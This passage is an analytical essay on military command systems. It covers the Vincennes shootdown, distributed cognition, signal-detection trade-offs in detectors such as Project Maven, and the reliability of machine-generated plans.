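The account of the track-number sequence relies heavily on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* nevertheless tells it as fact. The tapes support part of it. Around that time, an operator on *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the readout showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so the number had passed to a different aircraft.

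Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link, but that finding was about 4131, which never stood for two aircraft at once. It does not rule out confusion over 4474. Dotterway plotted the recorded altitudes against range and found an almost perfect correlation (−0.997) without the five-second reading, but only −0.293 with it. This confirms that the reading belonged to another aircraft, as its range already suggested. It cannot show that anyone passed the reading to the captain.

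The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Track 4474 dropped out of the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, apparently before the airliner came within 15 miles. The coordinator's false reports came later and, by his own account, at ranges of 11, perhaps 10, and 9 miles, which were the airliner's ranges and not the A-6's. A reused number could explain the false descent that a few sailors remembered from about 20 miles, but it does not easily explain the coordinator's reports.

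The stress explanation also has a gap, because several people remembered a descent. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) gives Rogers's quotation from the Navy medical team, which called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all distort the data in the same way. That objection is strong only if the five worked independently. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in an endorsement of Fogarty's report that three others had supported the coordinator and that it was unclear whether they had reached the same view on their own. People who shared busy voice circuits with the coordinator may have been more like the analysts who copied than those who worked independently. Errors of memory may have added to the agreement, since Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after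 the missile struck.

Roberts leaves the question open, and the evidence does little to settle it. It shows that accurate altitudes were available but false ones reached the captain. Some of the crew were using the accurate figures in the ship's radio warnings to the airliner, which quoted altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet.

David Carlson, who commanded another ship, *Sides*, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed *Vincennes* had a better radar picture. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. On *Vincennes*, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Carlson would have scored well on a test of his judgment alone, but the test would not have shown that his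 view never reached Rogers.

Under either explanation, the error reached the captain uncorrected because the large display could not show altitude in real time, the adviser did not check the reports, and Rogers relied on operators who he thought read the consoles better than he did. Fogarty recommended research on combat stress, which is largely about individuals, but also an option to show altitude on the large display and a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. The altitude display would have contradicted the false reports whether they came from a stressed sailor or a reused number, so designers could choose that repair without first settling which explanation was right.

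It is less certain that this would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching during a battle and had not answered warnings. The premise that outcomes depend on connections is plausible here, but nobody can rerun the seven minutes to prove it.

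### What kind of thing a command system is

None of this requires anyone to say that *Vincennes* itself believed it was under attack. "The headquarters is a cognitive system" can mean at least three things:

- The headquarters is a useful unit of study.
- It produces knowledge that its members could not have produced separately.
- It literally thinks or knows, as a person does.

Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* distinguishes between several claims in Hutchins's work. Hutchins recommends watching people at work, and he also describes a team and its tools as processing information. Neither claim commits a researcher to saying that an individual's thinking extends outside the head, or that a whole team is an agent with its own memory and perception. But Hutchins sometimes goes that far, attributing remembering and even confirmation bias to a navigation team and arguing that such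 words apply to it literally.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to treating whatever influences thinking as part of it. A lamp depends on a power station, but the power station is not part of the lamp. In the same way, a chart can be indispensable to a navigator's thinking without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa call this mistake confusing causal coupling with constitution. Blomberg reports that they would describe Hutchins's subject as naturally occurring computation, and that they think cognition, as a matter of fact, happens only in brains. Their objection counts against the claim that the chart is literally part of the navigator's thinking, but not against the advice to study the chart, because an error in it can still run a ship aground.

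Another philosopher, Robert Rupert, argues that the marks and messages a group passes around are not mental representations. A pencilled line on a chart means a bearing because people have agreed that it does, but he thinks the contents of a mind need a different basis. Blomberg adds a difficulty with Hutchins's own way of drawing boundaries, which is to put them where less information flows. A navigation team has such places inside it, such as the telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the recorder. By that test the team looks like several units joined by narrow channels, and so would most headquarters, where sections exchange short messages and briefings.

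Blomberg suggests that a system might have a claim to group agency if its working depended on representations that no member held as their own. The internal number that Aegis kept for the airliner and the intermediate values inside a neural network could both be candidates. This only makes it intelligible to say that such a system is literally an agent. Showing that it has a mind would take a further argument, which Blomberg does not claim to have.

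Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt accept distributed cognition but hold that only people know things. As Blomberg explains Giere's position, "cognition" is mainly a specialist's term, so researchers may apply it to any system that produces knowledge. "Knowing" and "remembering" are everyday words, which Giere would reserve for people. When a navigation team produces a position, the plotter knows it but the chart does not. On this view, a headquarters can produce knowledge as long as somebody in it ends up knowing something. The view also fits the *Vincennes* case well, since Aegis held the airliner's altitude and a few sailors briefly knew it, but the captain did not.

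John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, raises a similar doubt about machines. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to write answers that look like a fluent speaker's. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough to understand them. Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese, and Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and still not understand it.

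Hutchins reinterprets Searle's Chinese room in *Cognition in the Wild*. He treats the room as a cultural system whose abilities differ from those of the person in it, as he found on the navigation bridge. He adds that cognitive scientists were wrong to take such systems as models of the individual mind. In Bazerman's (1996) summary, Hutchins charges them with modelling the formal symbolic tools that people create, not people's thinking. This is an effective reply to anyone who would judge the room by testing its occupant, but it does not answer Searle's question of whether anything in the room understands Chinese, because the room can give good answers either way.

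Designers need the claim that the system is a useful unit of study. They also need the modest version of the claim about knowledge, that a good arrangement of people and machines gives the right people the knowledge they need. Blomberg sees no problem with tracing representations through a workplace to understand the work and decide what technology could do there. Pfaff sometimes goes further and writes of knowledge shared among human and nonhuman agents. His case for designing the whole system does not depend on that language, and dropping it would avoid suggesting that a machine could be responsible for a decision.

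### Who is aware of the situation

Human-factors researchers have had a more practical version of this argument. The most widely used account of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who defines it in three steps: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. On this account, awareness belongs to people, and team members can share it where their tasks overlap. Researchers can measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking each person what was happening.

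Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and colleagues proposed in 2006 that situation awareness belongs to a whole system, including its technology. Each person or device holds part of the picture, and the parts must be compatible but need not be identical. A missile operator and a navigator can look at the same contact but need different facts about it. Researchers using this approach map which pieces of information a task uses, who or what holds each one, and how it passes between them. Endsley objected in 2015 that displays and databases hold data but are not aware of anything, and that her own approach already covered teams and the displays they use. Stanton and his colleagues replied that a collection of individual measurements leaves out the interactions that produce a system's performance.

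On *Vincennes*, an investigator using Endsley's method would have asked Rogers for the aircraft's altitude trend and found that he had it wrong. An investigator drawing a map like those of Stanton's group would have found the correct altitude in Aegis, on the consoles and in the radio warnings, and asked why it did not reach him. Measuring individuals identifies who lacked the information, and the map helps explain why. It would be misleading, though, to count the ship as aware because a computer held the right figure. A designer can accept Endsley's objection, which guards against that mistake, and still use the map.

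### When one member is enough

Studying one member is enough when the fault appears in that member tested alone and its connections to the rest of the system make little difference to the repair. If a detection model misses vehicles under snow whenever developers test it, they can retrain it without interviewing the operations officer. An analyst who consistently misreads radar images needs training, regardless of where the reports go afterwards. Even on *Vincennes*, engineers could have watched one operator use the transponder device and found that it did not follow the selected aircraft.

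Swapping people between crews in a simulator can help show whether an error comes from one person or from the whole system. If several competent crews make the same error with the same equipment and procedures, the cause is probably the way the system is set up. If the error follows one person from crew to crew, studying the whole headquarters is probably a waste of time. Some results fall between these extremes, such as when only inexperienced crews fail and only under a heavy workload, and these require studying both the individuals and the system.

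Wider studies are also expensive and can still fail to find an answer. The *Vincennes* investigators had second-by-second computer data and statements from several ships, but no one had recorded the crew's internal voice circuits, which carried the false altitudes to the captain.

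## Machine sorting and anomaly detection

Developers can measure a detection model's error rates outside a headquarters, but they can't determine from those rates alone which of two models a headquarters should use. That also depends on how many alerts the staff can check and how well they check them. If a model detects more enemy vehicles but also raises more false alerts than the staff can handle, they may find fewer of the vehicles.

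### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each observation a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. An observation might be a small square of a satellite image, and the score might reflect how closely it resembles the missile launchers in the model's training images. Launchers usually score higher than other objects, but the scores overlap. A launcher half hidden under trees may score lower than a fuel truck in plain view. Developers can catch more launchers by lowering the threshold, but the staff will then get more false alerts about objects such as fuel trucks.

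Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse this trade-off. According to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, one of its first applications to human perception was wartime radar, where an operator had to decide whether a mark on the screen was an aircraft. The theory separately measures how well a person or machine can tell targets from everything else and how much evidence either needs to answer "yes". Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that it applies to a person, a machine or the two together, so researchers can compare all three on the same scale.

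Four quantities describe a detector's results:

- The base rate is the share of all observations that matter.
- Sensitivity, which software engineers call recall, is the share of the observations that matter for which the detector raises an alert.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the observations that don't matter for which it raises an alert anyway.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real.

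A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate may still be wrong in 99% of its alerts. If nearly everything in the images is harmless, 1% of the harmless things can far outnumber all the real targets.

Police in Roseville, California, had a version of this problem with cameras that read number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. In 2023 and 2024 the cameras sent them 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and possible felonies, and the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). The manufacturer, Flock, says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. At 96%, a camera would read all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷), if its errors were independent. Most misread plates match no wanted plate and cause no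 alert, but the cameras scan so many innocent cars that the few false matches can outnumber the correct ones.

Flock blamed older hardware and cameras that were too high and too far from the road. Some of the errors were not independent, because the software wrongly flagged one man's car at least six times by reading a 9 as an 8. The 71% figure covers only alerts, so it does not show how many stolen cars the cameras missed.

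### What counts as normal

A launcher detector finds a kind of object that its developers have already seen. To build an anomaly detector, developers also need a model of what is normal, so that the system can flag departures from it. Maven has mainly detected known kinds of objects. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven's image recognition, and its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described anomaly detection as Maven's next chapter in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). His examples were an enemy truck in an unexpected place and a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or not busy at all. He asked whether the agency had "established a baseline everywhere", which is a much larger task than collecting pictures of known objects.

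The widely spaced vehicles in Pfaff's valley show why the baseline matters. Suppose that in past images of this enemy's defensive positions, the vehicles were 100 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation (the typical variation around the average) of 20 metres. A group spaced 180 metres apart is (180 − 100) ÷ 20 = 4 standard deviations from the average. If the threshold is 3, the software raises an alert. But if the enemy usually leaves 160 metres between vehicles in open country, with the same variation, the same group scores only 1 and the software raises no alert. A real system would combine many more features, including how regular the spacing is, but its scores would still depend on past data.

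A high anomaly score means that something is unusual, but not necessarily important. Vehicles might spread out, for example, because a field has flooded. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* makes a related distinction between warning, which looks for differences from a past baseline, and targeting, which has to separate combatants from non-combatants. An anomaly score helps with warning, but it does not make the distinction that targeting requires.

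An enemy who can guess the baseline can hide something important inside a normal pattern, for instance by moving missile launchers at the spacing and speed of a supply column. The enemy can also repeat something unusual until it becomes normal. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of Project Maven, described a possible case in a podcast interview, Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). She said that a Chinese exercise around Taiwan might one day be cover for an invasion, and that the United States would find it very hard to recognise that moment. She thought AI might help by finding predictive patterns. It might, but every exercise that ends peacefully also adds to the record of what normal exercises look like.

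Updating the baseline more often does not solve this. Weekly updates let the software adjust quickly to snow or a new road, but they also let an enemy make a build-up look normal within a few weeks. With yearly updates, a slow build-up stands out for longer, but so does every change of season.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data and computing power often help solve a puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle. They do not by themselves solve a mystery, such as what an enemy intends, and Pfaff counts deception among the mysteries. Anomaly detection doesn't fit fully into either group, because calculating how far the vehicles are from normal is a puzzle, but the enemy has some control over what normal is.

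### Two detectors and one review team

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000,000 observations in a day and 100 of them matter, a base rate of 0.01%. Its staff can review 1,000 alerts a day and take them in order of arrival. They can choose between two detectors. Detector A has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detector B has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

Detector A raises alerts for 95 of the 100 observations that matter and for 9,999 (1%) of the other 999,900, a total of 10,094 alerts. The staff can review about a tenth of them, including about 9.4 of the real ones. If they recognise 90% of those, they find 8 or 9. With detector B, they have time to review every alert, including all 80 real ones. If they recognise 97% of those, they find about 78.

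| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 500 |
| All alerts | 10,094 | about 580 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| Alerts the staff review | 1,000 | all |
| Real alerts they see | 9.4 | 80 |
| Share of those they confirm | 90% | 97% |
| Finds | 8.5 | 77.6 |

The system with the more sensitive detector performs worse. This result assumes that real alerts arrive evenly through the day, that each find is worth the same and that alerts nobody reviews the same day become useless. It also ignores any harm from false alarms that reviewers wrongly confirm. The number of reviews matters much more than the difference between 90% and 97%, since even perfect reviewers would find only 9 with A. If the staff could review more than about 9,200 alerts a day and still confirm 90% of the real ones, A would be the better choice.

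The staff could also review A's alerts in order of score. If all 95 real alerts were in the top 1,000, the staff would find about 86, which is better than B. If the scores above the threshold were unrelated to which alerts were real, they would still find 8 or 9.

Signal detection theory gives a more realistic estimate. It usually models the scores of targets and of harmless things as two bell curves of equal width. Researchers call the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). To give 95% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, A's threshold must be 1.64 standard deviations below the centre of the target curve and 2.33 above the centre of the curve for harmless things, so its d′ is 1.64 + 2.33 = 3.97. For B, the same sum is 0.84 + 3.29 = 4.13. The two detectors are almost equally good at telling targets from harmless things, and differ mainly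 in where their thresholds are.

Reviewing A's top 1,000 alerts has the same effect as raising its threshold until only 1,000 remain. With a d′ of 3.97, about 80 of those would be real, and the staff would find 72 of them if they recognised 90%, or 78 if they recognised 97%. Ranking therefore removes almost all of A's disadvantage. It is less useful when alerts arrive one at a time and the targets move, because the staff can rank only the alerts that have already arrived, and a launcher may leave before the day's list is complete.

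Reviewers see only the observations that the machine flags, so they can remove its false alarms but cannot catch its misses. With B, 20 of the 100 observations that matter never reach a person. Spot checks would hardly help, since those 20 are among 999,420 observations that raised no alert. Someone who checked 1,000 of those observations at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20. Developers therefore need test images with known target locations to measure misses.

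This is a reason to set thresholds low, but only if the staff can keep up with the alerts. If they review A's alerts in order of arrival, the detector misses only 5 of the 100 real targets, but about 86 more are in alerts that nobody opens. An enemy can cause the same problem for B. If 2,000 cheap decoys also trigger alerts, the staff receive about 2,580 alerts and still review 1,000. They open 31 of the 80 alerts for real targets and recognize about 30 of those targets, even though the detector is as sensitive to real targets as before.

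### Choosing a threshold for people and machine together

Robert Sorkin and David Woods worked out the general form of this problem long before Maven, in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). They had in mind factories, airliners and power-station control rooms, where an automatic alarm prompts a person to look at the data and decide whether something is wrong. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this setting does not give the best results for alarm and operator together. They concluded that designers could make large gains by setting the threshold in light of the operator's workload.

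With detector B, for example, the staff have time to review 1,000 alerts a day but receive only 580. If developers lower B's threshold until it raises 1,000, then under the bell-curve assumption 84 or 85 of them will be real instead of 80. But real alerts will also be a smaller share of the total, and the staff will have less time for each alert. The change is worthwhile only if the staff still recognise at least 92% of the real ones. The developers can't find out whether they will by testing B alone, and the answer may differ between a quiet day and the middle of an attack.

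In Sorkin and Woods's model, the person and the alarm monitor the same process through separate channels whose noise is partly correlated. In imagery, a cloud that hides half a vehicle from the software also hides it from the analyst. The analyst is therefore a weaker check on the software than someone with a different source, such as radio intercepts.

Designers also cannot assume that people respond optimally to alarms. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests earlier research suggesting that people need less evidence to say "yes" after an alarm, but adjust less than they should. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. People can also defer to a machine too much. In either case, a threshold that would be best for ideal reviewers may be wrong for a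 particular staff.

### How rarity affects reviewers

The example assumed that reviewers recognise fewer of the real alerts when they use A, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

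*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other things about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The average shift may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because researchers published mainly the striking results.

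Feedback made the effect stronger. People told after every image whether they were right are mostly told that there was nothing there. Headquarters staff rarely get such immediate feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate how much these staff would miss.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering, based on 60 people who searched for rare or common targets. A commander could tell people to report weaker signs if they miss targets because they want too much evidence, but shorter shifts might do more good if their minds wander.

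Neither remedy would necessarily work, because the effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only method that helped was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback. This method also made them report more targets that weren't there. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

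A detector changes how rare targets are for the people who review its alerts, because its precision becomes their base rate. About one in 7 of B's alerts is real, compared with one in 106 of A's, which is close to the 1% rate at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. If A's reviewers missed that many, they would find 6 or 7 of the 100 observations that matter. The 97% for B is probably generous too, since people in some experiments have missed 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contained one. But even if B's reviewers missed 40%, they would find 48, so B would still rank above A. How well people would do without a detector, with one target in 10,000 observations, is much less certain because few experiments have tested target rates below 1%.

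Some systems also show the images that raise no alert. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested one that adds a message to some or all of the images. They asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 breast scans each. Thirty of the scans contained a cancer, and the aid correctly flagged 20 of them. It also flagged 90 healthy scans, so 18% of its alerts were real, slightly more than for detector B. Overall, people missed more of the cancers that the aid had not flagged, although those scans were also on the screen. The difference was larger when the aid labelled every scan than when it commented only on suspicious ones.

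One of the four experiments, in which the aid's message was "Cancer Likely", had the opposite result, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no comparison group that worked without the aid, so the results do not show whether people did worse with it than they would have alone. Even so, the results suggest that keeping the other images available is only a partial safeguard. An analyst who can open any image in Maven may still look less carefully at the unmarked ones.

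### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The first public accuracy figure for Maven was about 80%. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the software achieved this when identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video about a week after combat trials began. Manson's book gives a less favourable account of the early years. According to Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had become somewhat useful.

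The two figures do not necessarily conflict. A detector can find 80% of the vehicles in a video and still be wrong in most of its alerts if it also marks many rocks as vehicles. "Accuracy" could mean either sensitivity or precision, and a commander who hears only that word cannot tell how many alerts the staff will have to discard. A detector with low precision can still be useful. Kraus reports that during one American raid, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

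The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Those numbers describe an older version of Maven. They seem to measure how well each side recognised objects, without a false-alarm rate for either, and they don't account for how much each can search. Analysts who have time for only a tenth of the images would find about 8% of all the objects at 84% accuracy, while software that searches every image at 60% accuracy would find 60%. Manson said in an interview with The Wire China that the people who built Maven had made much the same argument to her, and that they had struggled to test the early algorithms against people because they had no baseline for human performance.

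Manson also described how far accuracy fell when conditions changed. The accuracy of algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made it useless for assessing damage. The team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain their models, after which the scores began to recover. By May 2022, three months after the invasion began, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine. According to Kraus, it sent 70 on some days with Maven's help and 267 on the busiest.

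Three months is a long time at the start of a war, and NGA has since been working on a shorter cycle with GAMBLER, a system that lets units build their own detection models from drone images in the field. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said this takes hours or days instead of months. Faster retraining helps most when the enemy's equipment is already in view, as the column outside Kyiv was. Before a war starts, developers may have few pictures of what their models will need to detect.

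The United States has been collecting pictures of Chinese ships since 2023, and its military has demonstrated an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. In the interview with Bateman, she said that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the drones she had investigated, partly because it is hard to fit the software to many different aircraft. She gave no percentages for ships or drones, so these results cannot be compared with the 2024 test.

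Official figures since then have mostly covered speed and volume. Whitworth told the 2025 symposium that the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80% in a year, and he described speed as the best measure of how the year was going. He also announced that NGA had accredited two models under a new scheme meant to ensure that models are reliable enough to identify targets. In 2026 the agency opened another accreditation campaign for computer-vision models, due to run until 21 July (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026). By April 2026, US Central Command had reported hitting more than 12,000 targets in Iran in a war in which Maven's computer vision was in use, according to Hendrix's discussion with Manson in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026).

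Whitworth also mentioned "the millions of detects we get a day". A single headquarters making 1,000 decisions an hour, the rate Army leaders hoped to reach, would need almost six weeks of continuous work to go through one million. Many detections must be repeat sightings or objects of no interest, so nobody needs to review them all. NGA uses AI to help sift them, which adds a second threshold between the sensors and the staff.

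## Machine-generated explanations and plans

Once an alert reaches the staff, they have to work out what it means and what to do about it. Software has begun to help with both. Agent Network, a project in a January 2026 Pentagon strategy, launched that June. A later article in War on the Rocks describes it as turning intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds. An analyst can check whether a detected tank is real by opening the image, but no image shows what an enemy intends or whether a plan will work, so the staff need some other reason to rely on what the software proposes.

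### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction applies a rule to a case, and its conclusion must be true if the premises are. If only supply trucks have three axles, then a three-axle truck is a supply truck. Induction extends a pattern from past cases to new ones. In an example from Pfaff, enemy vehicles have attacked every time observers saw them in a V formation, so the vehicles now in that formation are about to attack. That conclusion can be false even if every past observation was correct.

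Abduction is reasoning from a surprising observation to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. In the valley, the surprise is the vehicles' odd spacing. The spacing would make sense if they were protecting a hidden air defence battery, so the staff have reason to suspect one. But it would also make sense if the vehicles were a feint, or if a flooded field had forced them apart. Abduction produces candidate explanations, which the staff then have to test. They deduce what else they should see if a battery were there, such as radar signals or missile deliveries, and send sensors to look.

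People easily mistake abduction for deduction, and Pfaff does so in his own example. He presents this argument as a deduction: all supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys; these trucks have three axles and are travelling in a convoy; therefore they are supply trucks. The conclusion does not follow, because missile transporters might also have three axles and travel in convoys. It would follow if only supply trucks did so, as Pfaff assumes a few lines earlier. Without that assumption, the argument offers one good explanation of the convoy, and a staff that took it for proof would have no reason to look for another.

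Pfaff thinks AI is especially valuable for abduction, because it can help a staff generate and refine explanations before the uncertainty is resolved. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that generative AI cannot reason abductively, since it draws on patterns in existing material. Their evidence is an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025, in which students on a course for Army strategists used Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI, to work out a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. The lead facilitator thought the students should have considered Taiwan, but it was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output.

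This is weak evidence of a general inability to reason abductively, since the students missed Taiwan too. A fairer test would be to ask several models what the scenario had left out. The episode does show a practical danger, because people and software working from the same incomplete briefing can overlook the same thing.

### Is a feint a puzzle or a mystery?

Software should help most with what Kay and King call puzzles, which more data can help solve, and less with mysteries such as an enemy's intent. The boundary between them is unclear, partly because Pfaff defines mysteries in two ways. In the monograph, a mystery may have a solution, but it may be impossible to tell when someone has found it. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter commentary published the same month, describes mysteries as having no objectively correct solution. The difference matters for the vehicles in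 the valley. If the enemy commander has ordered a feint, "this is a feint" is correct and an intercepted copy of the order could settle the question, so the question is a puzzle by the second definition.

But the enemy might have planted the order for the Americans to find. The real order might also tell the vehicles to attack if the defenders do not react. Whether this is a feint would then depend partly on what the defenders do next, which no sensor can observe in advance. The question therefore contains a puzzle about which orders exist and a mystery about what they will lead to. A staff can use software to search for the orders, but should prepare for both a feint and an attack.

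Predicting an enemy's intentions in a new war is difficult partly because the data are likely to be sparse, poor and manipulated. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) points out that machine-learning predictions tend to get worse under any of these conditions. This makes predictions of the enemy's intentions less reliable, but not impossible in principle.

### How a language model writes a plan

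A language model starts with a piece of text, such as a planner's question and supporting documents. It calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process. The choice usually includes some randomness, so running the model several times gives different answers. A planning system can use this to produce several explanations of an enemy's behaviour, or several candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. It can then have the model compare them with the commander's aims and rank them.

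A machine-generated plan can read as competent even if no one has checked whether the units can carry it out. Pfaff reports that Donovan, like most such systems, cannot calculate movement over terrain. Its answers to planners' questions about terrain or movement rates are guesses.

Suppose 60 vehicles have to travel 40 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, 100 metres apart. The first arrives after two hours and the last about 18 minutes later, since the column is 5.9 kilometres long. If a bridge on the route cannot carry tanks and the detour adds 30 kilometres, the last vehicle arrives after about three hours and 48 minutes. A language model that has no map might write "about two hours", which sounds reasonable, but an attack timed on that figure would begin before the tanks arrived.

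Developers can deal with much of this by connecting the model to a route planner and a database of bridges. The model then only has to pass on the right vehicles and destinations and report the result, though it can still leave something out. Wilcox and Metcalf also found that language models had no reliable memory beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In a long planning session, a fuel limit from the first hour could disappear from later plans.

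### Trusting a system for its record

People often trust instruments they cannot explain. Computational reliabilism, an approach associated with the philosopher Juan Durán, applies the same idea to software. On this view, users are justified in believing a system's output if there is good evidence that the system is reliable, even if they cannot follow how it works. Pfaff lists four indicators of reliability, which are much easier to apply to software that recognises tanks than to software that forecasts what an enemy will do.

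| Indicator | Tank classifier | Forecast of enemy intent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation: the model is correct and gives accurate results | Developers test it on images whose contents they know | Developers can test it on past wars, but a language model may have read how they ended |
| Robustness: it works in varied conditions | Developers repeat the test with snow, smoke and camouflage | The enemy can create conditions that nobody has tested |
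| Record: where it has succeeded and failed in use | Analysts count correct and mistaken identifications | Results may take months, and acting on a forecast can change them |
| Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the other evidence is adequate | Analysts can usually agree on what is a tank | Specialists may disagree about the same enemy |

Pfaff objects that a good record is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a new situation, and that an output can be true without being useful. He also notes that a system can be right for the wrong reason, like a well-known program that distinguished huskies from wolves by whether there was snow in the picture. Reliabilists can reply that a robustness test with the backgrounds swapped would expose that fault. Such a test is harder to design for a forecast of intent, because nobody knows which features of past wars would mislead the system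 in the same way.

His strongest objection is that a single forecast or plan often cannot be checked even afterwards. If a model gives a 70% chance that the enemy will attack and no attack comes, the forecast may still have been sound. But people can score many forecasts together. Suppose that on 100 occasions a model gives a 70% chance that an enemy battalion will cross a river within a day. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that things happen about as often as it predicts, there should be about 70 crossings. If the occasions are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.6, so a total of 50 would be strong evidence that the model overestimates the risk. Ten forecasts would give the staff much less evidence, since five or fewer crossings would occur about 15% of the time even if the model were well calibrated.

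Calibration alone is not enough. If the enemy attacks on 30% of days, a model that gives a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide when to be ready. A better model might give 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, with attacks occurring at those rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

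Pfaff therefore goes too far when he includes calibration among the indicators that help least with predictions. A headquarters can build a useful record of forecasts on questions that recur and have clear answers within days. The record is less useful for rare decisions, such as whether to start a war, and acting on a forecast can also distort it. If the staff reinforce the river bank because of a forecast and the enemy then stays away, the forecast counts as a miss even though the reinforcements may have prevented the crossing.

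Plans are harder to score because a commander carries out only one. Nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available. A staff can simulate every plan, but the scores then depend on how the simulated enemy behaves.

### The planning sprints at Nellis

The best-known comparison of machine and human planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the two-week sprints held in 2025, software companies built tools alongside battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks.

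Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the third sprint, held in September 2025. Six companies and one military team tested tools for producing courses of action, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

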